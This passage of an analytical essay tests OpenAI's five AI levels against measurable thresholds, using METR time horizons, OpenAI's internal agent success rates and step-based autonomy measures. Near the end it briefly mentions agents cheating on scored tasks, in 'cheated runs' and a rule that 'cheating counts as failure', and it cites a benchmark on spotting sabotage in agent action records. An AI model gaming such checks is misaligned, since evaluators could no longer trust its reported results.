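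| How much faster insiders are | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times | 6.6 times | 8.2 times |
| 10 times | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 18 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

At ten times, about six months of progress is left at OpenAI and seven at Google. A threefold gap isn't far outside the 2.3-fold uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found in METR's horizons.

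This correction is only right if OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers' time. OpenAI defined its "research intern" milestone by the time a skilled researcher would take, which suggests that they do. If the estimates were for an ordinary programmer, the 33-fold gap would remain. Even if the correction is right, it doesn't make the agents any more useful to OpenAI. If its staff can do a job in 16 minutes, an agent that does it for them saves at most 16 minutes of their time, even if a newcomer would need almost three hours.

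Real requests also include some that nobody could complete as written. If 15% are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all requests. On the October curve above, the impossible requests make the 80% horizon eight times shorter but reduce the 50% horizon by only about two fifths. Horizons at high success rates are therefore very sensitive to impossible requests, which benchmark designers remove.

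Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so bad requests can't explain the gap unless his adjustment is too small. It is also debatable whether he should adjust for every bad request. A good colleague who gets a vague request asks what it means or makes a sensible guess, and an agent that can't do either is worse at the job, but no amount of skill would help with an impossible request.

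OpenAI cautions that part of this improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. The overall success rate would then rise from 23% to 46% only if easy requests grew from less than a fifth of the total to just over half. Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, though a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

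The bias can also go the other way and hide progress. As models improve, researchers may give them vaguer and harder jobs of the same length, which would hold down the success rate. Naam's most serious claim, that the gap is widening, depends on researchers not having done this. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

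The two-point estimate above is consistent with his claim about the direction. OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule, horizons should have doubled every 3.7 months and nearly quadrupled between March and October. The estimated 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.3. I would put little weight on the 80% figure, but the 50% figure also fell short of the rule's prediction. Google published figures for only one period, so nobody can check whether its gap is growing too.

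Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of an expert's real work, and probably right that AI has improved more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. But his factors of 33 and 41 overstate the benchmarks' error, because much of each factor may come from whose time is counted.

Short horizons don't stop people from finding agents useful, either. Infobae describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. During peaks of use, two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. They also complained about low-quality output that needed close review. A researcher who can start four attempts and throw away the bad ones can do well with agents that fail half the time, if the failures are easy to spot.

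### Counting steps instead of hours

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) rejects human completion time as a measure of task length because it mixes the demands of a task with differences in people's ability. It also rejects a raw count of the agent's actions, because that depends on the agent's tools and habits.

They instead take the record of a run and group its clicks and keystrokes into steps with a purpose, such as changing the fonts in a presentation. Small steps make up larger ones, so a single run contains pieces of work at many sizes. The complexity k of a piece is the number of smallest steps inside it. For each k, they calculate SR(k), the share of pieces that the agent completed, and choose a required success rate H. Autonomy is then the highest complexity at which the agent meets the requirement:

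Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

This measure resembles a time horizon counted in steps instead of minutes, and the user chooses the required success rate, H. It avoids fitting a curve, but it can give odd results when success doesn't fall steadily as steps are added. An agent that succeeds on 85% of one-step pieces, 70% of two-step pieces and 82% of three-step pieces has an autonomy of 3 at an H of 80%, although it falls short of 80% on two-step pieces. Wang and colleagues find weak results on some of the simpler tasks, so the problem isn't only theoretical.

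The step count is also only a rough guide to complexity. When the researchers asked a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it rated the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

They applied the measure to published runs from their collection of 43 agent benchmarks. In software engineering, where developers have concentrated their efforts, success dropped sharply as complexity rose. Agents had greater autonomy on design tasks. They were better at self-contained activities, such as reasoning and producing output, than at finding information or coordinating with other people. Results also depended on the software around the model. On coding tasks of medium complexity, the OpenHands scaffold did better than SWE-agent.

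Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had a complexity above six, so we can't tell from the data how far agents get in most domains. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 7.6% of American employment but dominate the benchmark tasks. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples cover management and 0.3% cover legal work.

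Wang and colleagues use the measure to advise people on how much to delegate. If an agent succeeds less than 80% of the time on "implement a reinforcement algorithm", they recommend splitting the job into smaller parts that it can do at 80% or better. This works if a person checks each part before the next begins. Without checks, an agent with a 90% success rate on each of four parts would complete the whole job about 66% of the time.

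### Which work a threshold covers

A general threshold for "agents" would have to average over kinds of work, and someone has to choose the weights. Weighting the five kinds of work in the table of OpenAI's rates equally gives an average of 48%, just short of a 50% threshold. Leaving out inference and serving code raises the average to 54%, so the same agents would pass.

Weighting horizons by how many people do each kind of work would be less arbitrary, but most occupations haven't been measured. If an agent had to pass in every kind of work, the date of arrival would depend on the kind it does worst. By that standard, agents probably haven't arrived, because METR's evaluation-design test had no successes.

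Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that more data alone would not let us say how much better one model is than another. We would also need a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Every existing measure, he says, tracks something related to ability but can give a distorted picture of it. His argument weakens the case for a single number for agency, but it is less damaging to a horizon for one kind of work, which only has to predict the length of task an agent can finish in that kind of work.

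So a threshold makes sense only if it specifies the kind of work, the task length, the success rate, who or what judges success, and whose working time defines the length. By September 2026, agents could probably succeed half the time on software tasks that a program can check and that take a newcomer a working week. By October, they still couldn't succeed 80% of the time on hour-long tasks from OpenAI's own research.

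## What a horizon threshold does to the order of the levels

OpenAI numbered its levels, and most people take the numbers to mean that Reasoners come before Agents and Agents before Innovators. This order could mean that each ability requires the one before it, only that AI systems pass the threshold for each level at an earlier date than the threshold for the next, or that each level is more useful than the one below it.

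A stage that usually comes before another isn't always necessary for it. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some walk without ever crawling.

### Does an agent have to be a reasoner?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of the prerequisite claim in September 2024, just after the company released its reasoning model o1. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that he put o1 at the beginning of level 2 and said it was exciting that this level "enables level three relatively quickly". He was combining the prerequisite claim with a prediction about timing.

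If agents are just systems that take actions, as in OpenAI's document, the prerequisite claim is false. A program that checks the weather and tries a second website when the first is down needs hardly any reasoning. GPT-4 was also repairing software inside SWE-agent when OpenAI's leaders still put the company at level 1.

The claim is easier to defend if "agent" means a system with a long time horizon. Kwa and colleagues write that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. On this view, a long task is many small pieces of reasoning done without a fatal error. An agent that finishes a hundred-step task half the time must get about 99.3% of the steps right, since 0.993^100 is about 0.5. If a reasoner is a system that gets at least 99% of such steps right, every agent of this kind is a reasoner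 by definition, and no experiment could find an exception.

But this is a much weaker claim than OpenAI's. The steps are small ones, such as opening the right file or noticing that a test passed for the wrong reason, whereas level 2 is about problems that take a doctorate. A model could be excellent at the small steps and hopeless at quantum chemistry. The definition establishes only that a system can do single steps before it can do long strings of them.

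The arithmetic also assumes that the agent gets one try at each step. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a weak model gets each one right 10% of the time. Without feedback, it would finish the job about once in ten billion attempts. If it can try each step up to 50 times and check each try with a test, it gets through each step 99.5% of the time and finishes the job 95% of the time. A real agent would do worse because its retries aren't independent. A model that misunderstands a bug will probably misunderstand it again. Still, a good test can replace a lot of reasoning. The prerequisite claim is strongest for work where the agent gets no outside feedback about its mistakes.

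The best reasoner isn't always the best agent either. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, which is mostly reasoning. In software engineering, which is closer to agents' work, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. This suggests that beyond the amount of reasoning an agent needs, more reasoning ability doesn't automatically make a better agent. It doesn't refute the claim that reasoning is a prerequisite for agency, because both models may be well past that amount.

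### Reasoning measured in minutes

A time horizon can be calculated for any collection of tasks that people have been timed on, including tasks that involve no actions. The *Think Fast* study did this for models that have to answer immediately, without writing out any working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, repeats the test on OpenAI's newest model. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer.)

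The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks, including arithmetic, science questions, puzzles and short programming problems. They told it not to plan or check anything and to begin its reply with the final answer. They put its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 under similar conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for Astra using only mathematics.

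The range depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people from 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks and the suite had too few long tasks for it to fail, so the fitted curve was almost flat. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of imaginary benchmarks when the shortest has two-hour tasks.

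| Imaginary benchmarks | Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 minutes to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 minutes to 37 minutes |

A commenter objected that the assumption contradicts the curve fitted to the real data. The researchers replied that a nearly flat curve is not very informative either, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, scoring 31% on sudoku and 15% on the number puzzle KenKen. It seems very unlikely that a model could solve a 96-hour problem in its head. But the assumption largely determines the upper end of the range and hardly affects the lower end.

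Astra's horizon also varied widely between benchmarks. On the 16 where the researchers could fit a usable curve, it ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions, with a median of two to three minutes. That median understates Astra's horizon on the whole suite because it leaves out the benchmarks that were easy for Astra. At an 80% success rate, its horizon across the suite, including the imaginary benchmarks, was about a minute and a half.

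| Model | How it works | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Answers immediately | 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Answers immediately | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| GPT-6 Astra | Writes out its reasoning and uses tools | About a working week, according to Faisal |

Assuming a 40-hour working week, Astra's horizon is between 40 and 300 times longer with tools than without them. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the press figure has no stated success rate. It also doesn't include a model that writes out its reasoning but has no tools, so it can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of tools.

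One experiment suggests that extra tokens can help a model even if they contain nothing useful. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to each competition mathematics question raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points. The gain was under four points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, but Astra already scored 89% there without any working.

Putting both abilities on one scale creates a problem for OpenAI's order. A system with tools can choose not to use them, so its horizon should be at least as long as that of the same system without tools. In practice tools can distract a model, but a well-designed scaffold should prevent most of this. If Reasoners and Agents had to pass the same tasks at the same success rate, Agents would therefore arrive first or at the same time. OpenAI's order makes sense only because it gives Agents much longer tasks, which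 take several days of actions, while Reasoners solve problems that a person with a doctorate can solve without tools.

### Moving the Agent threshold

Comparing dates requires a test for the Reasoner threshold. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 was the first model to beat a group of experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond. The experts averaged about 70%. This is a company's claim about its own model, but its date matches the one Altman gave for level 2. The table uses that date for level 2 throughout and varies only the length of task an Agent must complete half the time.

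| Agent threshold | First model past it | Compared with o1 | Which level came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | GPT-4, March 2023, on METR's older suite; clearly by GPT-4o, May 2024, on the enlarged one | 18 or 4 months earlier | Agents |
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 months later | Reasoners |
| 24 hours | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 at the latest | Up to 24 months later | Reasoners |

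The order of Agents and Reasoners flips at a threshold somewhere between 4 minutes and an hour. The best horizon grew from about 5 minutes in May 2024 to an hour in February 2025, doubling roughly every 2.5 months. On that trend, it would have been about 15 minutes in September 2024, when Reasoners arrived. Agents therefore came before Reasoners if the threshold for Agents is below about 15 minutes, and after them otherwise.

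The general rule is

gap = D × log₂(L / H)

where L is the Agent threshold, H is the best horizon on the day that Reasoners arrived, and D is the doubling time. A negative gap means that Agents came first. For a 24-hour threshold, L/H is 96, which is 6.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that gives a gap of about 24 months and a date of September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was already about a working week by then, so the real crossing was probably a few months earlier.

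Altman's "relatively quickly" is right for an hour-long threshold, which a model passed five months later, but debatable for Bloomberg's "several days", which models took up to two years to reach. METR's March 2026 correction doesn't affect this, since it amounts to at most a third of a doubling, or about a month.

The required success rate can also reverse the order. The 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the best 80% horizon in September 2024 was probably about 3 minutes. If an Agent had to complete 4-minute tasks 80% of the time, the first one would have arrived about a month after o1, whereas at 50% it arrived at least four months before o1.

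The Reasoner threshold is just as easy to move. Suppose a Reasoner must match the experts on GPQA Diamond without writing out any working. GPT-5.5 got 64% that way, a little short of the experts, and GPT-6 Astra got 89%. Of the two, only Astra qualifies, in September 2026. That was 19 months after the first model passed an hour as an agent and seven months after Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, so under this definition Agents came before Reasoners at either horizon.

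### Is a higher level more useful?

A higher level might be more useful even if it didn't arrive later, but the evidence for this is mixed. Agents at OpenAI are much more reliable at answering technical questions, which the lower levels of chatbots and reasoners also do, than at writing code to serve finished models. A manager who can't check the work might reasonably want the answers and not the code.

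Long horizons aren't necessary for agents to be valuable either. Naam puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks at only about 16 minutes. Yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that when OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents, but 40% of a research team is still a lot to offer for agents that are reliable only on short tasks.

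A horizon also leaves out speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model took about 40 minutes per task on the desktop-software benchmark OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher.

An Innovator may be useful at a success rate that would make an agent worthless. Lewis points out that for an ability such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. Suppose an attempt at an open problem costs $1,000 and a solution is worth $1 million. Trying is worthwhile if the system succeeds more than once in a thousand attempts, provided that checking the answers is cheap. An agent that books the right flight once in a thousand attempts is useless. So Innovators could become useful long before anyone trusts an agent with a day's work, which would reverse OpenAI's order.

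### Is invention just a longer task?

Like level 3, level 4 has more than one wording. OpenAI's document, as Axios reported it in July 2024, describes Innovators as AI that "can aid in invention". Bloomberg's version is AI that can come up with new innovations. The document's wording is much easier to meet, since even a chatbot that suggests a useful compound to a chemist aids in invention without taking any actions. Under that wording, an AI could be an Innovator without being an Agent.

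By the same wording, AI has probably reached the Innovators level in mathematics. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* mentions that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. That puts the arrival of Innovators in the same month as the latest date for 24-hour Agents, and before any model has been shown to complete a full working day's task 80% of the time.

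On one view, invention is only a very long task, and so belongs on the horizon scale. A proof is a long chain of reasoning steps, and a computer can check each of them, just as a test suite checks a program. In late November 2026, TheZvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. If the report holds up, a lot of invention in mathematics may well be a matter of keeping a long argument correct.

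Even then, nobody could say what horizon the proof represents. METR measures the length of a task by timing people who complete it, and no person had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The length would be hard to determine even if someone had succeeded. Suppose 100 mathematicians each spend a year on a problem, and one solves it. METR's method drops failed attempts, so this would count as a one-year task, but anyone who wanted the problem solved would have had to pay for 100 years of work. The more original a result is, the more of the human effort goes into failed attempts, and the less the successful person's time reflects the total effort.

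On the other view, invention takes a different ability, judging which ideas are worth pursuing. The best evidence for this comes from the METR tests that Newsroom America described, where models did worse than people at the short task of scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers also thought they were better than the models at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them wasn't sure he would keep this advantage for long.

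Each view is probably right about a different kind of invention. When a program can check the result, as in formal mathematics, invention resembles the long software tasks on which models have improved fastest. Task length isn't the main difficulty for inventions whose value takes months to judge, such as a new research direction. The "Innovators" level covers both kinds, and AI could become capable of one years before the other.

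### Why an organisation doesn't fit on the scale

Companies do long jobs by dividing them into short ones. On a car assembly line, each worker does a job lasting about a minute, and together they build something that would take one person weeks. METR deliberately leaves this out of its time horizon by counting easily divided work as many short tasks.

OpenAI's own use of agents shows how much the total work agents do can differ from their horizon. The agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. The higher figure is nearly 46 hours of work in 24 hours, so several agents must be working in parallel. By mid-October, over 10% of researchers ran at least 16 at once. Running twice as many agents would double the hours without changing the horizon.

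OpenAI's fifth level could come before its third on some definitions. A customer-service company whose tasks all take ten minutes might need only short-horizon agents and a good way to divide up the calls. A company that designs aircraft engines has some tasks that can't be split, and it would need agents that can complete the longest of them.

Both companies would also need somebody to divide the work, notice when two pieces conflict, and decide what to do when one fails. METR's tasks don't test these skills because each task is self-contained. At OpenAI, the researchers who start the agents do these jobs.

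Dividing the work doesn't make it more reliable. If 20 agents each do one piece with a 90% success rate, all 20 pieces will be right only about 12% of the time. That would be disastrous for an engine but tolerable for a call centre, where it would still mean about 18 satisfied customers out of 20. How much failure an organisation can absorb depends on how much its pieces depend on each other, and a time horizon measures neither that dependence nor the ability to manage it.

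### An order that could be wrong

Horizon thresholds can't be passed out of order, by construction, because success falls as tasks get longer on METR's fitted curve. A model that succeeds half the time on 24-hour tasks must do at least as well on one-hour tasks, so the first model past one hour can't arrive later than the first past 24 hours. Similarly, no model can pass a given length at 80% success before passing it at 50%. In practice, agents sometimes fail at simple tasks and succeed at harder ones, but the fitted curve smooths out this variation.

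The order of the levels would still hold if every horizon were off by a constant factor. Lewis argues that benchmarks can roughly rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Ordering the levels requires only a ranking, so his criticism weakens the case for levels less than it weakens claims about the speed of progress.

But OpenAI's levels don't lie along one horizon. A science exam, several days of actions, an invention and a company are different things, and the order between them is a claim about the world. For anyone to be able to show that it is wrong, each level has to state its kind of work, task length, success rate and scoring. Level 3 might then read:

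> **Agents (software).** The system completes at least 50% of a fixed set of software tasks without human help. Each task takes a skilled programmer new to the project about 24 hours of work and is hard to split into independent parts. A program scores the results, people review suspicious runs, and cheating counts as failure.

GPT-6 Astra had probably reached this level by September 2026, depending on whether the "work week" in the press accounts is a 50% horizon and on how METR counted cheated runs. o1 had passed the Reasoner test on GPQA Diamond two years earlier, so with the level defined this way, "Reasoners before Agents" is a true claim that could have turned out false. The claim doesn't cover agents that click through websites, whose horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in 2025. Those agents would need their own version of the level.

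The 24 hours refer to how long the task would take a programmer, so an agent can't reach the restated level just by running for several days, as it could under Bloomberg's wording.

### The case for keeping the ladder

Supporters of the levels could reply that this criticism treats a set of names like a scientific instrument. Altman has said that OpenAI made the levels because the term AGI had become "so overloaded", and five plain words are easier to discuss than one that everybody defines differently. The company also presented the levels as a work in progress rather than as established fact.

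The ladder can also be a plan. A company that expects better reasoning to help its agents has good reason to work on reasoning first, even if agents don't strictly need it. The plan seems to have worked fairly well, since horizons began to grow faster at about the time of the first reasoning models. But developers were also training models to use tools, so the timing doesn't prove Altman's claim that reasoning enabled agents.

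When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the model had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether it met the definition. Axios' report of the briefing doesn't mention OpenAI's five levels, although they were supposed to track progress towards AGI. That fits the idea that the levels are a vocabulary rather than a test a system has to pass.

The defence works for the names and the plan, but not for statements about where a company stands, such as Altman's about o1. These are claims of fact that investors and governments may act on. Someone who says a system has reached level 3 can keep the word "Agents", but should add what kind of work it does, how long the tasks take a person, how often it succeeds and who checks the results.
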